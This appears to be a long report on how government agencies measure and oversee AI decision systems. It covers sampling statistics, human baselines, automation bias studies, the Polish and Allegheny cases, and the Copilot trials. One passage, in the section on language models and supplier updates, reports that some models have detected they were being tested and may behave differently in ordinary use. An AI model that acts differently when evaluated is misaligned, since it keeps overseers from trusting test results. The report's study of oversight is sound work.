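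n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old error rate (0.02) and p₁ is the higher rate the agency wants to detect (0.03). Using 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. Using 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. The two square roots are about 0.140 and 0.171, so the numerator is about 0.14. Dividing by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives about 1,400 cases.

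In a sample of 1,400 cases, the agency should expect 28 errors if the error rate is still 2% and 42 if it has reached 3%. A sensible rule is to investigate if there are 37 or more. An agency that re-decides 500 cases a week will complete the sample in three weeks, while one that re-decides 50 a year will need 28 years.

Larger changes are easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes only about 400 cases. But the formula applies only if the agency already knows the old rate accurately. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample too, it needs about 3,000 cases from each period.

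An agency that is mainly worried about wrongful refusals can save a lot of work by sampling only refusals, though it then learns nothing about wrongful approvals. If 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, the 2,000 wrongful ones make up 10% of them. If wrongful refusals rose to 3,000 and total refusals stayed the same, that share would rise to 15%, and re-deciding about 250 refusals would be enough to detect the increase.

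#### Errors that affect a small group

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of claimants and its error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises from 2% to only 2.1%. A random sample of 1,400 cases would include about 70 from the group. Those 70 would contain one or two errors before the change and about three after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

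To detect a rise from 2% to 3% within the group, staff need about 1,400 of the group's own cases. The size of a plain random sample that will contain them is:

total sample = cases needed from the group ÷ the group's share of claimants

This gives 1,400 ÷ 0.05, or 28,000 cases, which is more than most agencies could re-decide. The agency can instead sample the group separately, drawing 1,400 cases at random from the group and another 1,400 from everyone else, for a total of 2,800. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

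If an agency samples equal numbers of cases from a group that makes up 5% of claimants and from all other claimants, it must weight the results by each group's share of claimants to get the overall error rate. If it finds errors in 6% of the smaller group's cases and 2% of the others, the overall rate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.2%. Combining the two samples without weighting would give 4%, because the smaller group makes up half of the cases sampled.

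Separate sampling works only if the agency knows who belongs to the group. Many agencies have good records of age but not of ethnicity or disability, so they may have to ask a sample of claimants to volunteer the information. Finding a higher error rate also doesn't establish its cause. The cause might be the system's use of a particular fact, which an altered-case test can check, or something like poor translations of the group's documents.

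### Overrides, complaints and changes in the incoming cases

The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. A sudden jump after a software update is a good early warning of a problem. If the agency assigns files to reviewers at random and one of them overrides 10% while a colleague overrides 1%, they are probably applying different standards. A low rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that staff accept whatever it proposes. Overrides can also be wrong, so the sample of cases to be decided again should include them.

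Complaints can reveal problems that deciding a case again would miss, such as a confusing letter or a website that fails at weekends, but people complain only about what they notice. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit of the national tax agency's phone lines by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, found that complaints about agents' service rose by 145% between the 2021–22 and 2024–25 financial years. Over the same period, the share of calls that reached an agent within 15 minutes fell from 54% to 18%. The number of complaints alone does not show how much of the rise came from wrong answers and how much from callers already annoyed by the wait. The tax agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who had failed to get through.

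User ratings can even fall as accuracy rises. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three trials of AI Answers, a service that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to answer questions from Canadian government web pages. Measured accuracy rose from 94% to 95% and then 96.7%, while the share of positive feedback fell from 88% to 77% and then 65%. The last trial covered more complex topics, which may explain some of the fall. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy people. Most of the Canadian ratings were positive, however, so an agency cannot assume it knows in which direction its own feedback is biased.

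Watching the incoming cases takes the least staff time. The agency compares this month's claims with the ones it used for testing, looking at characteristics such as age, income and type of employment. If the share of claimants on four-weekly pay goes from 3% to 9%, the agency can find out within weeks, before any appeal reaches a tribunal. This matters because, as Rao and colleagues point out, correct answers to compare against often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. But a change in the cases does not prove that accuracy has fallen. And if the legislature raises the income limit, many of the right answers will change even though the claims look the same.

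### Canada's tax agency and the human baseline

A system's error rate is hard to judge without a human baseline, which is how often staff get the same kind of case right without the system. Between February and May 2025, the Canadian auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's staff with general questions. They also put six questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) noted that Charlie was a rule-based system, so it was not a language model.

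The auditors then listened to a sample of the agency's own recordings, which included questions about callers' personal accounts. The table gives the share of accurate answers by human staff:

| Subject | General questions, auditors' calls | General questions, recordings | Account questions, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 80% | 71% |

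Charlie answered two of its six questions accurately. Other AI chat tools available to the public got five out of six.

Charlie's score alone is not enough reason to switch it off, because its users would then have to phone a service that was often wrong about the same kind of question, if they got through at all. Charlie's 33% also can't be fairly compared with the human staff's 17%, which covers only individual tax, while Charlie faced two questions from each of the three subjects. The simple average of the staff's three scores is 42%. Six questions are also far too few. Two right answers out of six are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and five with about 36% to nearly 100%. The public tools may well have been better than Charlie, but a proper comparison would put the same few hundred questions to the staff, to Charlie and to any replacement.

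In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency objected that the headline figure of 17% came from just 50 calls and that general enquiries are only about a fifth of the total. Its own reviews of more than 100,000 recordings a year put accuracy at 92%. The small sample matters less than it seems, because a result of 17% from 50 calls still implies a true figure below about 30%. The second objection is fair for the phone service as a whole, but Charlie could answer only general questions, so those are the right ones for comparing it with staff.

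The 92% is unreliable because the agency's evaluators missed errors, as auditors found when they checked a sample of its quality reviews. The evaluators had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% complete. In one case an evaluator had checked a single answer and passed the whole call, although the other answers were wrong. The agency had increased its reviews from almost 20,000 calls to more than 132,000 in a year, which reduces the role of chance but does not stop evaluators from overlooking mistakes. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), several evaluators now assess each member of staff, and team leaders do not assess their own teams. This helps prevent favouritism, but the evaluators still need to check every answer in a call.

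A human baseline should include speed as well as accuracy. Ho and colleagues report that the US tax authority's help line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time in 1987. By 2008 its error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers waited longer and fewer got through. A chatbot that is slightly less accurate than such a service might still help more people, depending on how much harm its wrong answers do.

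Ho and colleagues also address the objection that it is unfair to require tests of AI when many agencies have never tested their staff. State unemployment call centres, for example, do not monitor accuracy the way the tax authority does. Ho and colleagues concede that the concern is legitimate, because strict tests for AI alone could prevent a better system from replacing a bad service. They propose matching the amount of testing to the risk and letting an agency without a baseline measure one while it introduces the system. This is a reasonable compromise, as long as some cases still go to staff who work without the system.

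### Leaving a random share of cases to staff

The US legal scholars Engstrom and Ho (2020) proposed "prospective benchmarking" to keep such a baseline up to date. When an agency adopts an AI system, it sets aside a random share of cases for staff to decide in the old way, then compares the two sets of decisions for accuracy, bias and time taken.

It is essential to choose the cases that go to staff at random, so that they differ from the rest only by chance. Engstrom and Ho show why with the example of the US Social Security Administration, which tried grouping similar disability cases so that staff could specialise. It compared the branches that had volunteered with those that had refused. The volunteers may have had keener managers, so nobody could tell whether the grouping or the management had made the difference.

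Suppose the agency with 100,000 claims sends 2,000 of them to caseworkers who work without the system. If the caseworkers approve 65% and the system approves 60%, the agency knows that they differ but not which is right. It needs a panel to re-decide those 2,000 claims and another 2,000 from the system, without knowing whether a caseworker or the system decided each one. If the panel finds errors in 5% of the caseworkers' decisions and 3% of the system's, the system's error rate is lower by 2 percentage points, give or take about 1.2.

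Repeating the comparison every year would show whether the system's advantage was shrinking. An agency's contract could also require the supplier's system to do at least as well as staff in the comparison, even if the supplier kept the code secret. Caseworkers who regularly decide whole cases also keep the skills the agency will need if it has to suspend the system.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that some people miss out on a better system. In the example, staff would make about 40 more errors in their 2,000 cases than the system would have. Engstrom and Ho accept that this objection is strongest for technology already known to work well, but argue that agencies usually do not know how a system will perform until they use it. The agency can also correct any errors the panel finds, so the main drawbacks are the staff time and the delay. Once several rounds have given the same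 result, the agency can set aside fewer cases.

If nobody yet knows whether staff or the system is more accurate, assigning claimants by lottery gives everyone the same chance of the better process, though some might still find it unfair. Introducing the system office by office would make the outcome depend on where people live. Ho and colleagues cite an argument by other legal scholars that randomised trials are compatible with US administrative law, even though they are always somewhat arbitrary. A lottery is harder to defend when the system pays people in a day and staff take six weeks. For claimants with no other income, the agency should either guarantee a quick human decision or leave them out of the lottery, even though the results will then not apply to them.

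Staff may also stop being a fair comparison for the system. The Social Security Administration has a tool that flags certain faults in draft decisions. Caseworkers who have used it for years may learn to look for those faults and miss others, even when the tool is switched off. Engstrom and Ho suggest including staff with long experience from before the system arrived, but that works only until those staff retire.

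Finally, caseworkers who fear for their jobs may take extra care over the comparison cases, and those who like the system may take less. Engstrom and Ho recommend having them work in teams, which makes a deliberately poor effort less likely. They add that extra care could be useful, because it may uncover mistakes that developers can fix. This is true, but extra care also makes ordinary casework look better than it is. An agency could limit the problem by mixing the comparison cases into the normal workload without marking them.

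Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases to set aside, how often to repeat the exercise, and who should decide whether to change or withdraw a system that performs badly. They also doubt that agencies will volunteer, since officials have more reason to publicise successes than to look for failures.

### Language models and supplier updates

A language model's answers vary, so rerunning a case that it got wrong may not reproduce the error. The agency should therefore save the answer the claimant received so that staff can check it. Rao and colleagues give another reason for checking real cases: some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

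Asking 1,400 different questions gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than asking 140 questions ten times each, because repeats add little information about the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. But repeating a fixed set of questions is useful for detecting change. If the agency puts the same questions to the old and new versions of a system, any consistent difference in the results is due to the new version.

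Ho and colleagues put three questions to the unemployment chatbots of 25 US states, most of which were not language models. Only 14 gave a useful answer about how to file a claim. Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but the chatbot could not list the documents a claimant needs. Recognising a question is evidently much easier than answering it. The researchers asked the chatbots of the five states that used generative AI another 11 questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's each answered ten correctly, and South Dakota's answered three. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those of the best quarter, but then concluded that $7,000 was not enough when the best quarter was $3,000, which made the threshold $4,500. A claimant who trusted that answer might have given up and still rated the chatbot as helpful.

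A fixed set of test questions covers only what its writers thought to ask, and developers can tune a system to pass it. The agency should therefore keep some questions secret and regularly add new ones from real use.

Supplier updates cause drift even if the claimants, the law and the agency's staff all stay the same. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and new features. Each update also restarts the count of re-decided cases. If staff re-decide 100 cases a week and the supplier changes the model every six weeks, the agency will have only 600 cases for each version. It will then have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the rate from 2% only if the rate reaches about 3.6%. The agency can re-decide more cases, negotiate for fewer updates or run the fixed questions before each switch, and ideally it would do all three.

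According to Ho and colleagues, under US federal purchasing guidance, agencies should require a return to the previous version of a system if an update fails to meet performance standards. This is a sensible contract term, but it works only if the agency has set a standard, measured the update against it and made sure the supplier still offers the old version.

Agencies change their own systems too. AI Answers downloads government web pages when someone asks a question, so editing a page can change the answers. Its team also added special instructions within an hour of the announcement of Canada's 2025 budget. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency's newer generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. Any accuracy figure from before such a change needs checking again, so the agency should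 record the date of every change to the model, the instructions and the source pages.

Language models can also help check answers. In the third AI Answers trial, the accuracy figure included 174 scores produced by software. Automated scoring lets an agency check more answers, but staff have to measure the software's error rate by scoring a random selection of the same answers themselves. The software may be least accurate on new kinds of question, where the agency most needs accurate scores. People who score answers can also notice other problems, as officials in the Canadian trial did when they found outdated instructions on their own web pages.

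### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. To handle Ana's claim, an agent might read her form, look up her tax record, email her employer, calculate her income and draft the letter. If each action is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, it will complete only 74% of 30-step tasks without error (0.99³⁰). Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but one early misreading can also spoil every later step. The agency therefore has to measure success on whole cases and cannot rely on the accuracy of single steps.

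Measurement also has to cover the steps the agent took, because an agent can do something harmful and still reach the correct decision. It might award Ana the right amount after opening another claimant's tax record by mistake, or after emailing details of her health to her employer. Deciding the claim again would not reveal either action.

Checking the steps is expensive. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the cost of monitoring long agent tasks, and Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered across computer systems. In Ana's case, the tax lookup might appear in one log, the email in a second and the calculation in a third. Unless every action is logged with her claim number, a reviewer may be unable to put them in order. The agency could have staff review a small random sample of cases from beginning to end, and run automatic checks on every case for actions the agent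 should never take, such as opening the record of someone unconnected with the claim. It could also require staff approval before the agent does anything that is hard to undo, such as stopping a payment.

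## Studies of the staff who check AI decisions

Requiring staff approval before an agent stops a payment protects the claimant only if the reviewer notices when the agent is wrong. Most of the rules described earlier depend on reviewers noticing such errors. Psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise machines, often in aircraft cockpits. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer may refuse a claim because the system recommended refusal, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. Some people do the opposite and disregard a system's good advice after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

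### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or overturn a correct one. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. The reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 1% of the correct ones. The number of errors left after review is:

errors = E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × w

Here N is the number of recommendations, E is the number of wrong ones, c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct ones that they overturn. Reviewers miss 300 of the original 500 errors and add 95 by overturning correct recommendations. That leaves 395 errors, about a fifth fewer than before review.

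Now suppose the supplier improves the system so that only 100 recommendations are wrong. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, catch 40 of these but wrongly overturn 99 correct ones. The agency ends up with 159 errors, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything. Reviewers of an accurate system therefore have to be very reluctant to overturn its recommendations without good evidence, which is hard to combine with the vigilance the rules require.

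To measure c and w, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong. This is easy in a laboratory, because the researcher can plant the errors.

### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

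The comparison offers limited reassurance because it shows only whether people trust a machine more than an expert, and they may trust both too much. A school that would believe a consultant just as readily can still fire a teacher because of a bad prediction.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

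The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, but professional experience could also explain the result. If the scandal was the reason, the effect may fade as officials forget it or retire.

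In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Officers who behave this way will reject some faulty advice, but they will also reject sound advice that contradicts a prejudice, so an agency cannot count on a fair system to correct unfair staff.

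#### Following fair and biased advice equally often

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether reviewers stop a discriminatory AI system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased.

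Participants rejected about 45% of the advice, so they were clearly not rubber-stamping it. But they did not single out the biased system's advice for rejection, so their overrides gave no particular protection against it. An agency therefore cannot rely on a high override rate as evidence that its reviewers are catching bias. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override.

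#### Advice from language models

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 participants to choose three of five job candidates to interview, in each of four rounds. The first round had no AI advice, and later ones had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the bias, using rates from their earlier tests of real systems. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

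The four qualified candidates in each round had equal credentials, so nothing in the files contradicted the advice. A careful reviewer could defend each choice and still produce a discriminatory result that would show only in the totals.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which doctors did have contrary evidence. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The sample is small, but all of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, and training is the remedy agencies most often propose.

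The point at which reviewers see the AI's advice may matter more. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own verdict. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly if they saw it first. An agency could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision, but it would lose most of the time that the system was supposed to save.

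These participants had no real claimants waiting and risked no reprimand for a bad decision. Records from two public agencies show how staff behaved when the decisions were real.

### Polish job centres, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, that determined what help they could apply for. The system added up points for 24 items, such as age, disability and length of unemployment, using fixed rules rather than machine learning. Clerks collected many of the answers in interviews that seemed open-ended, but they had to choose each answer from a list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 permitted answers. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people landed in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The second group could apply for the widest range of help.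 Job centres offered very little to the third group, which included many people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions.

The ministry designed the profile as advice that clerks could accept or reject. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

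The clerks rarely overrode the system, even when they disliked it. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why clerks did not correct it more often. They found that policy and working conditions discouraged overrides, and that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. Niklas also describes clerks who adjusted a profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

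A clerk who picks the answers can influence the score before the computer calculates it, and the records will then show that the clerk accepted the profile. This may have helped some people get training they needed. But it also made the system look successful to the ministry, hiding faults that open rejections would have pointed to.

The scheme eventually ended after two outside bodies found fault with it. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled more narrowly that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

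### Allegheny County's faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model trained on past reports has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the child is to be the subject of another report or to be placed in care. If the estimated risk of care is in the top three bands, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to drop it needs a supervisor's approval.

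The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because certain database queries had returned zero instead of a person's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, realised that this fault had created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

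Workers took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but it chose different ones. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated score, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers sometimes overrode the mandatory label. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen showed as mandatory and dropped the other 34%. They dropped 43% of the cases that had the label only because of the fault. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only around 30% of the rest.

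The visits that followed suggest these were good decisions. In the same band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The outcomes of the visits matter because the recalculated score is only a prediction, and a worker who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory, and outside the highest band they showed little sign of noticing inflated scores. Some of those calls may have justified an investigation whatever the score. Still, an unnecessary investigation is serious for a family, and review did much less to prevent it than to prevent a missed case.

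### Why the two offices differed

The override rates are not directly comparable. Poland's figure covers all profiles, and nobody knows how many were wrong. Allegheny's figures for mandatory cases cover only reports at the top of the scale, where workers had the most reason to check the result. A low rate in Poland would have been appropriate if the profiles had been accurate, but the clerks' opinions make that unlikely.

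The most obvious difference between the Polish clerks and the Allegheny workers is how much time they had. The clerks said they had too little, while De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had time to inspect the underlying data.

Access to other evidence also matters. Allegheny's workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history when the model had received a zero. They could therefore check the score against evidence that did not share its fault. A Polish clerk had met the person and so also knew things that the score left out, but the official record of that meeting consisted of the same fixed answers that had produced the score, so a clerk who disagreed had little supporting evidence on file. The caseworker who reads only a faulty summary of Ana's telephone interview is in a worse position than either.

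Staff in both places had a reason not to override the system. In Allegheny, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, but the two then shared responsibility for the decision. The Polish clerk acted alone and might have to defend the change months later. Needing approval in advance may therefore discourage overrides less than the prospect of blame afterwards. Allegheny workers also needed no permission to investigate a family with a low score, which fits their success with scores that were too low. Call workers also probably fear missing a case of abuse more than making a wasted visit, which fits the same result.

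De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they ask whether later recruits would do as well. They also note that the tool displayed a number with no explanation. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers not to check the original data. The study cannot separate the effects of the workers' experience from those of the display, because the county did not vary either one.

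### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others require staff to keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

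Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid because, read literally, they allow any decision with nominal human involvement, such as an employee clicking "approve". Where staff have real discretion, they often use it badly. Police in London testing live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. US judges make the opposite mistake by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and studies have found that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

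Policies on meaningful oversight generally require that reviewers have the power to override the system, understand it and weigh all the evidence. The judges already had the power to override. On understanding, several experiments found that explanations made people trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted in people whom researchers had trained and told to verify the system's output.

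Green's second argument is that ineffective review does harm of its own, because it makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when passing sentence. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the court has no reason to allow a score that must not change the sentence, and its worries remain if the score does change it. Requiring human review also moves responsibility from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

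Some guidance treats frequent overrides as proof that review is meaningful. Green responds that if officials distrust a system so much that they want staff to overturn it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

#### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would not let the systems run alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the system is suitable for the decision, and show with evidence that the proposed form of review works and that the system improves the decisions of the staff who use it. The agency would then have to publish this justification, and could not use the system until it had passed a public, democratic review.

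Green's plan would reverse the burden of proof by forbidding an agency to use an AI system until there is evidence that its reviewers catch errors. The US memo asks for an impact assessment and suitable human oversight, but it does not require such evidence. The plan would be hard to carry out because the best evidence about reviewers comes from real use, though a pilot could supply some. The approval would also need renewing, since reviewers may become less careful over time.

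### Designing review that works

One reply to Green is that these studies mostly show people reviewing under bad conditions. If a clerk has no time, no independent evidence and a supervisor who dislikes changes, the office is responsible for the failure, which is little evidence of what a reviewer could do elsewhere. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, supports this. It found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the profiles, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) likewise treats the reviewer's expertise as something an agency has to arrange.

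The reply is right, and Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as contrary evidence. But it does not justify the rules governments have written, which usually require a reviewer but not the conditions under which reviewers succeed. The doctors in Pakistan had training and good evidence, and wrong advice still misled them, so an agency that claims its review works should have to demonstrate it.

An agency could test its reviewers at modest cost by slipping wrong recommendations into their queue, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners spot them. About 100 planted errors would show what share the reviewers catch, to within roughly 10 percentage points. Somebody would have to intercept the planted cases before any letter went out. The agency would also need to re-decide a sample of the cases in which reviewers overrode the AI,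 because the test does not measure how often they replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

### "Untenable" after staff cuts

Checking AI decisions takes staff, and some agencies are losing them. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

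Rojas still proposed giving the agents "minimal privileges" and a minimal role. They should run without a person only in an agency that has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The department would monitor the networks and tools continuously. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and said that whoever gives a child a gun is still responsible for the consequences.

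Rojas was talking about computer networks, where these controls make good sense because an agent that cannot open the payroll database cannot damage it, however badly it reasons. The controls would help less with benefit decisions. An agent allowed only to read Ana's file and recommend a result could still recommend the wrong one, and a network monitor would record nothing unusual.

The shortage of staff is a real objection to reviewing every claim, though. Spending one minute on each of 100,000 claims would take reviewers almost 1,700 hours, and a minute is too short to find a second payday in a set of payslips. Re-deciding a random sample of 1,400 claims would take less time, even at an hour each, but it would not help claimants outside the sample. An agency without enough staff to do both could have reviewers spend most of their time on the sample and on decisions that are hard to reverse,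 such as stopping a claimant's only income, and give them the original documents and enough time to read them.

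## Trial periods for AI systems

An agency can use a trial period to find out whether its reviewers have enough time and the right documents. Governments also use trial periods for new officials. Most new US federal employees serve a probationary period of one year, or two in some posts. Probation lets a manager see how somebody does the job before the appointment becomes final and dismissal becomes much harder.

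Until 2025, US federal employees normally became permanent when their probation ended unless the agency had acted to remove them. President Trump reversed this default in an executive order of 24 April 2025. The agency must now certify that keeping the employee advances the public interest, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Probationary Periods to Improve the Federal Service* (2025). According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it must do this in writing in the last 30 days of probation, or the employment ends automatically. Guidance from the federal personnel office, OPM (2025), puts the burden of proof on the employee. The order's stated reason, quoted in ClearanceJobs' *New rule lets agencies drop federal new hires without appeal* (2025), was that agencies had often given tenure to poor performers they should have screened out.

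A manager who forgot the deadline used to keep a bad employee. The same mistake may now end a good employee's job, which is hard on that person. An AI system has no salary to lose, so the case for ending its role by default is stronger than it is for a person.

### What happens when a pilot runs out

Many AI pilots continue unless somebody stops them, which was also the old default in the civil service. The US memo sets no maximum length for exempt pilots, such as the immigration service's relabelled licence-plate tool. New York City labelled its chatbot for businesses a "beta", a term that sets no end date.

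A sunset clause ends a law, programme or permission on a fixed date unless somebody with the authority renews it. When an AI system has no such clause, a critic who wants to stop it has to prove that it does harm, usually with data that only the agency holds. A sunset clause would instead require the agency to show that the system is worth keeping, so the agency would have a reason to collect and publish the data.

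A deadline does not guarantee a real decision, because officials can renew a system as routinely as they let a probation period run out. By the end of a two-year pilot, the agency may also have reassigned the caseworkers who used to do the job, so letting the system lapse would leave claims undecided. A sunset clause therefore works best if the agency must publish an evaluation some months before the deadline, and if enough staff still know how to do the work by hand.

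### Time saved and work done in the Copilot trials

A published evaluation is useful only if the trial could have produced an unwelcome result. In late 2024 the UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant that drafts documents, handles email and prepares slides. The largest trial involved 20,000 employees over three months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which GeekWire converted into roughly two weeks a year.

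Users estimated the 26 minutes themselves by imagining how long a document would have taken without Copilot. Nobody timed them doing the same work with and without it.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own three-month pilot, with 1,000 licences, and reached a less favourable conclusion. It found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on writing, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot than without. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported that staff made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Staff spent some of the additional time on tasks they took on only because they had the tool. The department found no evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity, and staff without a licence noticed no improvement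 in their colleagues' output.

Both results could be right. Someone who saves 26 minutes on a briefing may spend them on a second draft, an extra email or a longer lunch, which may be good for the employee without increasing the amount of finished work. But the department's failure to find an effect is not strong evidence that there was none, because only about 300 participants agreed to let it analyse their data and the evaluation did not estimate what participants would have achieved without Copilot.

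The department came close to a better design because it gave about 30% of the licences to staff chosen at random and the rest to volunteers. If it had also chosen 300 people at random to go without a licence, and counted something that both randomly chosen groups produced, such as letters that passed a manager's check, any difference too large for chance would have been due to Copilot.

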